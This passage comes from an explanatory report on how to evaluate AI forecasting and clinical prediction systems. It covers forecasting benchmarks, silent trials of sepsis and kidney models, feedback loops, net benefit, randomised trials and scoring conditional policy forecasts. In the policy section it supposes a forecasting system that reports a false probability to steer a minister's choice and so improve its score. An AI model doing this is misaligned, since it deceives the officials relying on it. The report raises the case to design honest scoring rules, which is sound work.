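The number that did significantly worse than the displayed price is therefore probably below 442. For the same reason, Cassi's system and the superforecasters should lead that price by more, roughly 0.030 and 0.025 respectively. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than the displayed price and 239 no higher than the newer one, though these counts are not adjusted for luck. Dominus did not report whether any entrant's lead over the displayed price would survive the correction.

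Murphy found a similar pattern in a backtest on ForecastBench questions. His system beat the base rate by 4.5 index points on dataset questions. It beat the market price by 2.3 points on market questions, but that lead was not significant with 200 questions.

Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market, and one anonymous entrant was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67 per cent of its forecasts. This does not prove that the leading systems copy the market. About half the market questions had prices within 5 points of 0 or 100 per cent, where any competent forecaster would end up close to the market. An entrant that only copied the displayed price would score about 71, well below the 76.6 of Cassi's system.

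### Other live tests

Other live benchmarks differ mainly in the type of forecast they collect. FutureX mostly grades answers rather than probabilities, so its results are of little use for judging calibration. Prophet Arena collects probabilities for events taken from prediction markets and calculates what a bettor who followed them would have earned.

*WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models the same information before each of the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup and let them search the web. On average, the models picked the right result (home win, draw or away win) 63.9 per cent of the time. Always picking the bookmaker's favourite would have been right 64.4 per cent of the time, and the models chose the favourite in 86 to 90 per cent of matches.

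The six models all made the same pick in 76 per cent of matches, and a majority vote was right only 65.4 per cent of the time. Agreement between AI systems is therefore weak confirmation that a prediction is right. The test provides less evidence about which model is best. Claude finished first, but it came first in only 54 per cent of tournaments simulated by resampling the matches, and five ways of adding up the points produced three different winners. The researchers criticise the models for predicting only 8 to 14 draws when 27 occurred. This is weak evidence of a fault, because the models could give only one answer and a draw is seldom the most likely of the three results.

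Real-money trading is a harder test because a trader has to beat the market price to make a profit. Astral Codex Ten reports that a start-up founder said the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. In a fair market, a trader with no skill has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this (35 divided by 2 million), whatever the bets. Luck would be a poor explanation if someone had picked out this trader beforehand, but the story reached the public because the trader won. Nobody has published a complete log of the bets or counted the people who lost their stakes.

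### What a hospital or ministry can learn from them

The benchmarks give good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast public events a few weeks or months ahead about as well as skilled people do. A ministry without its own forecasters has good reason to try one of these systems on such questions.

No market trades on whether a particular hospital patient will be readmitted, so an AI system predicting this would have no price to use. Without market prices, ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50 per cent, although they also had no web search, which a real system might have. FutureEval is closer to the hospital's situation because its bots could search the web and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts. But some of its questions also appear on Metaculus' public site, where a bot might find the crowd's forecast. Neither benchmark tests whether a system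 can interpret patient records.

Superforecasters can also be the wrong standard. Many AI systems now rank above them on ForecastBench's dataset questions, which the flu-bed question resembles. But Good Judgment says nobody would hire superforecasters to forecast temperatures, because meteorological models already do that job. The health ministry should likewise compare its adviser with the statistical model it already uses to forecast admissions.

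It should also work out its own equivalent of the 70.93. Suppose officials paste their statisticians' forecasts into the adviser's prompt, and over a year the adviser averages a Brier score of 0.17. That is better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50 per cent, but if the statisticians' forecasts would have scored 0.16 unchanged, the adviser has made them worse.

The systems at the top of these leaderboards are often not for sale. Hobbyists or students built seven of the top ten bots in FutureEval's spring season, and developers could change their bots mid-season. A supplier can't claim a winning bot's record just because it uses the same underlying model, since the prompts, search tools and method of combining forecasts may all differ.

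Good scores would also leave part of the adviser's job untested. ForecastBench accepts only yes-or-no questions, while the ministry may need a range for the number of beds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the harder problem may now be how to use accurate forecasts. A minister can do little with a probability without knowing the reasons for it and what would raise or lower it. The minister in the flu example needs to know how full the hospitals will be with and without the 400 extra beds. A record of forecasts about football, share prices and elections can't show whether an adviser would get that right.

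## Applying the standard in medicine

Hospitals can find out how well an AI system forecasts without a public benchmark, because they see new patients every day and learn many outcomes within hours or weeks. They usually collect live predictions through a silent trial, which hides the system's output from the staff.

### How a silent trial works

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The team's model uses ultrasound scans of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which of them have a blockage that will need surgery. Most of these infants have repeated scans for years, and some have painful tests with catheters and radioactive tracers, so a reliable early prediction could spare many of them this testing. The team worked in four steps.

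1. They trained the model on old scans and tested it on a fifth of them that they had held back.
2. They fixed the score above which the model would flag a kidney. They aimed to catch 90 per cent of blocked kidneys, because missing one is worse than a false alarm.
3. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on scans from clinic visits and recorded its predictions. The doctors treated the infants as usual, without seeing the predictions.
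4. The researchers later looked up which infants the doctors had sent for surgery, and compared.

The studies measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50. The Taiwanese readmission model's 82 per cent was an AUC of 0.82. The kidney model had an AUC of 0.90 on the held-back scans but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney.

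The main cause of the lower AUC on the new images was their file format. The old images were JPEGs and the new ones PNGs, and the AUC rose to 0.85 once the team saved the new images as JPEGs. The researchers had first suspected a change in the patients, since the new ones were younger and had more blockages on the right side, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped.

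That 0.85 is partly retrospective, because the researchers found the repair by studying the same patients. They therefore retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on later scans from 202 patients, where it reached 0.91 to 0.92. At the chosen threshold, it identified at least 97 per cent of blocked kidneys and correctly cleared just over half of the others. The model is now old, but it illustrates a kind of fault that tests on held-back data miss, because those data share the training set's format.

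Few silent trials are this thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. Most reported the AUC and similar statistics. Far fewer checked the system's outputs against clinicians' findings in the patients, and how much they checked varied widely. There are no formal guidelines for such trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). An international group, introduced by McCradden, London and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025), is drafting some. The group points out that a silent trial can also test whether the system fits the hospital's workflow and is fair to local patients.

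The log of a silent trial counts as a prospective record only if it is complete and sealed.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic patient records, built a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely used machine-learning model in health care.

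The first version of Epic's sepsis model did much worse in an outside test than in Epic's own. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, according to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of stays, yet it missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Of the patients it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, and these were the patients an alert was most likely to help.

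Much of the gap arose because Epic and the researchers defined the outcome differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The researchers used clinical criteria and didn't credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

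A later study went further and discarded all data recorded after doctors began to test or treat for sepsis. The model was then no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* puts its accuracy at 62 per cent before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 53 per cent before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the data the model uses reflect doctors' own suspicions. This inflates the score in a similar way to the leaks in language-model tests, although no information came from the future. Epic replied that hospitals had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes.

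In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, starting when each system switched the model on. Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

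| Health system | AUC | AUC before doctors showed suspicion | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 20% |

Live results can be as good as a developer's, or better. The second version did better than Epic's range at two of the four sites, fell within it at one and was just below it at the other. It beat the first version on the same patients at every site, and it kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. Wong and colleagues think it did best at Emory and MetroHealth because more of their patients arrived with sepsis already developing, which is easier to predict than sepsis that begins in hospital.

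The last column matters as much as the AUC. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. The third column uses a threshold that catches 60 per cent of the remaining cases. At Michigan, where 70 per cent of cases remained, that is 42 per cent of all sepsis cases. A hospital that read only the headline figures would expect to catch many more.

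The alerts were also live, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order them. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. They would rather have tested both versions silently, but the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts. The best time for a silent trial is therefore before a hospital adopts a system.

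### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored a silent log of the second version in two ways. The log covered 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area.

- **Per patient:** For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86.
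- **Per prediction:** At every hour of each stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUC was 0.62.

The per-patient method uses the outcome to decide which scores count. Suppose a patient's score sets off an alarm on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and sepsis begins on Friday night. The method counts only Friday's alarm. If another patient has three alarms and never develops sepsis, the method counts one mistake. It therefore records one correct prediction and one error for the two patients, although nurses answered six alarms, five of them false.

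The length of each stay can also distort the result. With a score every 15 minutes, a patient has 32 scores in the eight hours before sepsis, while the median patient without sepsis, who left after 4.7 hours, has about 19. If the scores were random and independent, the patient with sepsis would have the higher maximum 63 per cent of the time (32/51), so a useless model would appear to have some skill. The bias is reversed for patients without sepsis who stay longer than eight hours, but Tuttle and colleagues argue that the overall effect inflates the AUC.

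At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the number of false alerts for every true one changed even more, from about six when the researchers counted patients to 24 when they counted predictions. Many hospitals mute alerts for some hours after one fires. When the researchers simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because muting after early false alarms blocked later correct ones.

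Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Their hospitals had retrained the model, while those in Boston used the standard version. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients at the same hour of their stay, rather than pooling all hours. Sepsis and high scores are both most common soon after arrival, so a pooled analysis counts that pattern toward the model's accuracy.

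The right unit depends on the decision. If a high score puts a patient on a watchlist once, the hospital should count patients. If a nurse goes to the bedside after every high score, it should count the alerts that remain after any muting. The registration should name the unit. Otherwise, a supplier could choose between 0.86 and 0.62 after seeing both.

### What counts as sepsis

How the outcome is defined can also change the result. Dutta and colleagues ran a retrained second version silently on 198,494 encounters at nine Massachusetts hospitals in 2024, then scored the same predictions against three official definitions.

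| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The top and bottom rows differ nearly as much as the best and worst health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues. The model's AUC was highest under SEP-1, but a flagged patient was most likely to have sepsis under Sepsis-3, the definition the hospitals had used to train the model. Both results are correct, so a hospital should register the definition that matches the treatment it intends to give.

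Perhaps none of the three matches the moment when a warning would be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians, shown descriptions based on eight real cases, would on average have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At one threshold that Dutta and colleagues examined, the model's median warning came 3.4 hours before onset. The studies involved different patients, but the comparison suggests that many correct alerts arrive after a doctor would already have wanted to act.

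### How good treatment spoils a good score

Showing staff the predictions creates a new problem. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients and correctly gives each of them a 40 per cent chance of deteriorating. Another 18 of the 900 patients it does not flag will deteriorate. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment saves half of those who would have deteriorated.

| | Silent | Doctors act on the alerts |
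|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Share of deteriorating patients whom the model had flagged | 69% | 53% |

The forecast of 40 per cent was right, but the outcome rate in the log is 20 per cent. A rival model that gave these patients a 20 per cent risk would look perfectly calibrated and get a better Brier score (0.16 against 0.20), although it underestimated the danger by half. A hospital that trusted the log might switch to the rival, or recalibrate the good model until it no longer flagged patients who needed treatment.

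Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe such a model as a "victim of its own success". Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured the effect in simulations. When a model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of flagged patients who were at risk was wrong by about 65 per cent of its true value, though the model had not changed.

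They propose a correction. In the example, the alerts prevented 20 cases among 1,000 patients, or 0.02 per patient, and the model flagged a tenth of patients. Dividing 0.02 by 0.1 gives 20 per cent, and adding this to the observed 20 per cent gives the true 40 per cent. To use the correction, the hospital has to know how many cases the treatment prevented, which is usually what it is trying to find out. The method also covers only models that make one prediction per patient, so it would not work for a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

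A hospital could instead hide the alerts for a random sample of patients and score the model's predictions for those patients. Ansari and colleagues object that this becomes hard to justify once the alerts are part of standard care, because these patients may get worse treatment.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

Acting on a forecast can also make a harmful model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer of its dying patients because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the people it was helping.

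The invented figures below show what happens to the score, assuming that radiotherapy does not affect survival for patients with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the model's AUC improves because the two groups now differ more. An auditor who checked only the AUC would recommend keeping the model.

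A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model gave the second group a 40 per cent chance of survival and only 20 per cent survived, but it would not show why. The treated patients in the earlier example also had a forecast of 40 per cent and an observed frequency of 20 per cent, because treatment saved lives. The same gap would appear if nobody had acted on the forecasts and the model was wrong.

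Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Perfect calibration in live use is therefore a bad sign for a model that is supposed to improve treatment. The proof covers a simple case with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. It does not apply to forecasts that don't affect treatment, such as those used to plan hospital staffing.

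Retraining on the new outcomes can make matters worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that estimates a 9 per cent chance of survival for a transplant patient with failing lungs. The hospital reserves its artificial-lung machines for patients with at least a 10 per cent chance, so the patient does not get one and dies. After several years of such deaths, the retrained model estimates the chance at zero, even if the machines have improved enough to save some of these patients.

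A silent trial avoids these distortions because nobody acts on the forecasts. It can show whether the forecasts are right under current care, but not what will happen once doctors start using them.

### Net benefit

Before putting a model into use, a hospital can at least estimate whether its alerts would be worth answering. Net benefit counts the true alerts and subtracts the false ones, after multiplying the false ones by a factor that reflects how much they matter:

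net benefit = true alerts − false alerts × t/(1 − t)

Here t is the lowest risk at which the hospital would want to act. If it is willing to assess ten patients to find one case of sepsis, t is 10 per cent and each false alert cancels a ninth of the benefit of a true one. If it is willing to assess only five, t is 20 per cent and each false alert cancels a quarter of that benefit.

The results that Wong and colleagues report imply roughly these figures for every 1,000 patients, counting each patient once.

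| | True alerts | False alerts | Net benefit if t is 10% | Net benefit if t is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 25 | 165 | 7 | −16 |
| Emory | 21 | 63 | 14 | 5 |

Ignoring all the alerts would give a net benefit of zero, so a hospital like Michigan with few nurses to spare would do better without them at this threshold, despite the respectable-sounding AUC of 0.82. It might still find a higher threshold useful. Researchers usually plot net benefit across a range of t as a decision curve. Dutta and colleagues did this and found more benefit under SEP-1 and Sepsis-3 than under the surveillance definition, so the choice of outcome matters here too.

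Net benefit still counts every true alert as a gain, even if the doctor already knew or the treatment does not work.

### Why a randomised trial ranks higher

A randomised trial tests that assumption by comparing outcomes for patients whose doctors receive the advice with outcomes for similar patients whose doctors do not. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get the model, since a doctor who has seen the advice for one patient may treat the next one differently.

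A model's accuracy is not a reliable guide to whether using it helps patients. The radiotherapy model became more accurate as it did more harm. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of only 0.63 at Michigan but did some good at MetroHealth. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned emergency patients there to usual care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists also saw the model's warnings. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3.0 hours without them. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC alone might have rejected it and missed this benefit.

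Trials of language-model advice have so far measured doctors' decisions more than patients' health. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases to manage. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others and took about two minutes longer per case. This is good evidence that the advice improved their answers, but the trial did not test whether it improved patients' health.

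Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without an OpenAI-based assistant across 39,849 real visits to clinics in Nairobi. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. OpenAI helped to run the study, and fewer errors in the notes do not guarantee healthier patients. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to the effects of current systems.

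Most medical AI has no such evidence behind it. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,357 AI devices, but researchers had evaluated only three of them for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). About 2.5 per cent were linked to any registered prospective trial. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, López Medina (2026) reviewed 46 frameworks for testing or reporting on clinical AI and judged that only 11.4 per cent called for rigorous validation matched to the system's intended use.

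In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found that 70 of 86 trials had positive main results. That rate is high, possibly because some trials with disappointing results went unpublished. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviewed 54 trials published from 2017 to 2025 and found them too varied to combine into one estimate.

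The main argument against relying on trials is that they are slow. Balcarcel and colleagues note that a trial can take several years from planning to publication, by which time patients, treatments and the model itself may have changed. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, consider conventional trials ill-suited to AI systems for this reason and recommend adaptive designs, which allow planned changes during the trial. These objections concern how researchers run trials. An accuracy record still can't replace a trial, because even a very long record can't show what would have happened to the same patients without the advice.

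### What a record adds to a trial

A silent trial can spare patients and researchers a pointless randomised trial. If Kwong and colleagues had gone straight to a randomised trial, doctors would have received a warning about every kidney. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials before randomised ones for much the same reason.

The silent log also helps set the size of the trial, because it provides the rate of deterioration under usual care. In the example of 100 flagged patients, that rate is 40 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 20 per cent, a trial needs about 80 flagged patients in each group. If the treatment cut the rate only to 36 per cent, the trial would need about 2,300 in each group. Assigning whole wards or caregivers instead of individual patients raises both numbers, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

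During the trial, the hospital should keep the model running in the control group without showing doctors its alerts. Suppose 40 per cent of the patients it flags in that group deteriorate, compared with 20 per cent of those it flags in the group whose doctors see the alerts. The first figure confirms that the forecast was right, and the difference between the two measures the effect of acting on it.

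Researchers can also use the log to explain a disappointing result. If patients in the two groups do equally well, the forecasts may have been poor, the doctors may have ignored them, or the treatment may not have worked. Accurate forecasts in the silent group rule out poor forecasting. A record of what the doctors did after each alert helps show whether they ignored the forecasts or the treatment failed.

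The same approach could work for a language model that answers doctors' questions. Before the test results come back, the hospital would record the probabilities that the model and the doctors each give to the likely diagnoses. It could then check how often the model was right when the doctors were wrong, since those are the cases where advice could help most.

After the trial, the hospital can use the record to check whether the system still works. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes scoring each new prediction once its outcome is known, so that a hospital notices when calibration starts to drift. Treatment also shifts these scores, so a change is a reason to investigate, not proof that the model has failed. Fosset and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance which warning signs should lead to a new trial. When the supplier releases an update, the hospital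 can run it silently beside the version it tested, on the same patients. The trial's result probably still applies if the two versions flag nearly the same people at the same times. Otherwise, there is no evidence yet that the new version helps patients.

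## Applying the standard in policy

A hospital can treat thousands of similar patients, some with an AI system's advice and some without, and compare the results. A finance ministry decides on a stimulus once, for the whole country. The minister wants to know how unemployment will change with the stimulus and without it, but can only observe what happens under the option chosen.

Evaluators can score a conditional forecast, such as the earlier one about the 400 extra beds, once its condition comes true. A causal forecast predicts the difference in outcomes between taking a decision and not taking it. The minister needs the causal kind, which always involves at least one option that nobody tried. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) makes a similar distinction between being correct about observable conditions and about "counterfactual"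 ones. According to *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), Tetlock and two colleagues argued in 2017 that conditional questions about policy matter most to decision-makers but cannot be resolved in the real world.

### A helpful stimulus that looks harmful

Scoring only what happens can make a good policy look bad, even if every forecast is perfect. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong. The government adopts a stimulus in 80 per cent of weak cases and 20 per cent of strong ones, and the stimulus always cuts the risk of rising unemployment by 10 percentage points.

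| | Chance of a stimulus | Risk of rising unemployment with it | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak economy | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Strong economy | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Correct conditional forecast | | 42% | 28% |
| Correct forecast if a coin toss decided | | 30% | 40% |

The government tends to adopt a stimulus when unemployment is about to rise anyway. Of the cases with a stimulus, 80 per cent have a weak economy, so the risk is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 per cent. Of the cases without one, only 20 per cent have a weak economy, so the risk is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20, or 28 per cent. A minister who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that the stimulus raises the risk by 14 points.

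An adviser that reported 30 and 40 per cent would give the minister the right answer but get a worse score. In the cases with a stimulus, its expected Brier score would be 0.0144 higher than that of an adviser that reported 42 per cent, since (0.42 − 0.30)² = 0.0144. The gap would be the same in the cases without a stimulus. Good forecasting systems differ by about that much, so the ministry could easily choose the less useful adviser.

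The distortion arises because the government will know something about the economy that the adviser does not know when making the forecast. If both already knew the economy was weak, the conditional forecasts would be 50 and 60 per cent, and their difference would be the true effect.

In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight describes a play-money market from 2022. It implied an 18 per cent chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and a 5.4 per cent chance if it did not. A no-fly zone could well have raised the risk, but declaring one would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were willing to take other aggressive steps. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't measure the effect of the zone itself.

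Organizers of forecasting tournaments have sometimes promised more than conditional forecasts can deliver. In the Federation of American Scientists interview *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey*, Dempsey said the method would make the relative value of different climate policies "unmistakably clear". The method would do that only if nothing that affects emissions also affects which policies governments adopt.

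### Voiding the options not taken

The simplest way to score advice about several options is to register a conditional forecast for each and void those whose condition never comes true. Prediction markets do this by refunding the bets. The remaining forecasts are a fair test of the adviser's conditional probabilities, but they are distorted in the same way as the figures of 42 and 28 per cent.

Voiding also gives forecasters a reason to influence the decision. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager choosing between two developers. A market gives developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80 per cent chance. An expert agrees with the figure for B but believes A's chance is 70 per cent. The expert can earn money only by correcting the figure for A, and only if the manager hires A. The expert can therefore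 profit by pushing B's figure below 70 per cent so that the manager hires A, even though B is the better choice.

A supplier whose contract depends on Brier scores would have a similar incentive. Suppose a minister always picks the scheme with the highest stated chance of success, and the supplier's system estimates 60 per cent for scheme A and 10 per cent for scheme B. If the supplier reports both estimates honestly, the minister picks A and the expected Brier score is 0.24. If the supplier reports 5 per cent for A, the minister picks B, which has an estimated 90 per cent chance of failing, and the expected score improves to 0.09. The false forecast about A doesn't affect the score because A is never tried. A developer who trained a system on such scores could produce this behaviour without intending to.

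### Conditioning on more facts

Another remedy is to ask narrower questions. If the ministry asks about weak and strong economies separately, the adviser's answers are 50 against 60 per cent and 10 against 20 per cent, and both pairs show the benefit of the stimulus. Researchers at FRI told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional forecasts like these (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask people to forecast, but an AI system could forecast them all at modest cost. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no study of how well it works.

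Knowing which facts to include is difficult. As dynomight points out, the list needs every fact that influences both the decision and the outcome, and none that the decision influences. For example, if the ministry asked for the risk of unemployment at a given level of consumer spending, the answer would leave out any benefit the stimulus had through raising spending. Asking about an outcome that comes well after the decision ensures that the outcome didn't cause the decision, but something else could still have caused both.

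Narrower questions also resolve less often. With ten facts, most of the 1,024 combinations will never occur, so most of the forecasts will never get a score.

Companies already sell causal forecasts. FutureSearch offers grant makers estimates of how much an outcome would change with no, partial or full funding, and refers them to its forecaster's track record. A good record on questions whose answers become known is a reason to take the company seriously, but it can't test the estimated effect of a grant that was never made.

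### Letting chance decide now and then

A government can score causal forecasts if it sometimes decides at random. In dynomight's version, the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the decision-maker does whatever seems best, using the forecasts as a guide, and none of the forecasts are scored. On 20, a coin toss picks the option, and the forecast for that option is scored. Forecasters therefore have to predict what each option would do if it were chosen at random.

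Chen and colleagues proved that the choice between options must be partly random for a scoring rule to make honest forecasting each expert's best strategy. If an option has no chance of being chosen, two experts who disagree only about that option will expect the same score from any given report, so no rule can make each of them do best by reporting their own forecast. Every option therefore needs some chance of being chosen, and the score for the chosen option has to be divided by that chance. If an option with a 5 per cent chance is chosen, its score is multiplied by 1/0.05, or 20.

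Suppose the minister now takes the favoured scheme 95 per cent of the time and the other scheme 5 per cent. With the weights, the supplier's expected score is the sum of the expected Brier scores for both schemes. This sum is 0.33 with honest forecasts and 0.63 with the false forecast of 5 per cent for scheme A, so the false forecast now gives the supplier a worse score.

The weights also correct the stimulus figures if the government decides by lot, with an 80 per cent chance of a stimulus in a weak economy and a 20 per cent chance in a strong one. Weak economies that get a stimulus have a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and strong ones have a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. Weak and strong economies then count equally, and the average risk with the stimulus is 30 per cent instead of 42. If officials choose for reasons they don't record, nobody knows the right weights.

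Weighting makes the score very noisy. Suppose an adviser's Brier scores on an option average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the option has a 5 per cent chance of being taken each time. The weighted score is zero in 19 decisions out of 20 and 20 times the Brier score in the other, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.25. The ministry would need about 39 times as many decisions to measure the adviser's accuracy as precisely as if the option were always taken. With dynomight's die, collecting the 441 scored questions needed to detect a Brier difference of 0.02 would take about 8,820 decisions.

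A ministry makes many decisions about inspections, reminder letters or places on training schemes, but few about stimulus packages. When money is short, it can randomise without choosing an option it thinks is worse. For example, if a health ministry can afford extra beds in only half of its districts, and the need is similar everywhere, it can draw lots to decide which districts get them. Drawing lots would not be an acceptable way for NATO to decide whether to impose a no-fly zone. As a comment on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* notes, the method also works only for decision-makers who agree to it, so a ministry can't use it to forecast the effects of decisions by a foreign government or a court.

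### How AI does on conditional questions

AI systems nearly match top human forecasters on public benchmarks, but they do not seem to do so on conditional questions. According to Alexander, FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters but would gradually improve. They expected results from a new benchmark within a few months.

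Simulated worlds offer a faster test because researchers can replay them. The US intelligence services' research agency proposed such a test in 2017, in which forecasters would read reports on computer-played games of *Civilization*. Lee and colleagues at FRI used Freeciv, a free version of the game. They paused eight games at turn 60, continued each one 1,000 times with different random events, and took the share of continuations in which an event happened as its true probability. Each of 24 AI models read a report on a game, gave a probability for an event, received one true fact about what happened after turn 60, and revised its forecast.

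When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time, but by the wrong amount. The squared distance between their revised forecasts and the true probability averaged 0.119. None of the 24 models beat the base rate from other games, which scored 0.064.

This is weak evidence that conditional questions pose a special problem. The models' forecasts were also less accurate than the base rate before they learned the fact, and someone who ignored the fact but knew the event's overall probability would have scored 0.015. Most of the error therefore came from misjudging the game in general. The base rate drew on games that the models had not seen. The researchers also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, so a ministry that gave the same models more computing time might get better forecasts.

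The facts in that test were observations, not decisions. In an earlier version of the study, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) edited saved games, for example by adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and played on, but they describe these trials as demonstrations. The later version has a fuller causal test, with four simulated epidemics, each among 5,000 people. The models forecast how many people would be infected if 25, 50 or 90 per cent of the population received a vaccine on day 21.

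All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But the prompt included the vaccine's effectiveness, a 95 per cent cut in the chance of infection at each exposure. In real policy decisions, a measure's effectiveness is often the main unknown. Without vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations.

### Forecasting experiments before their results

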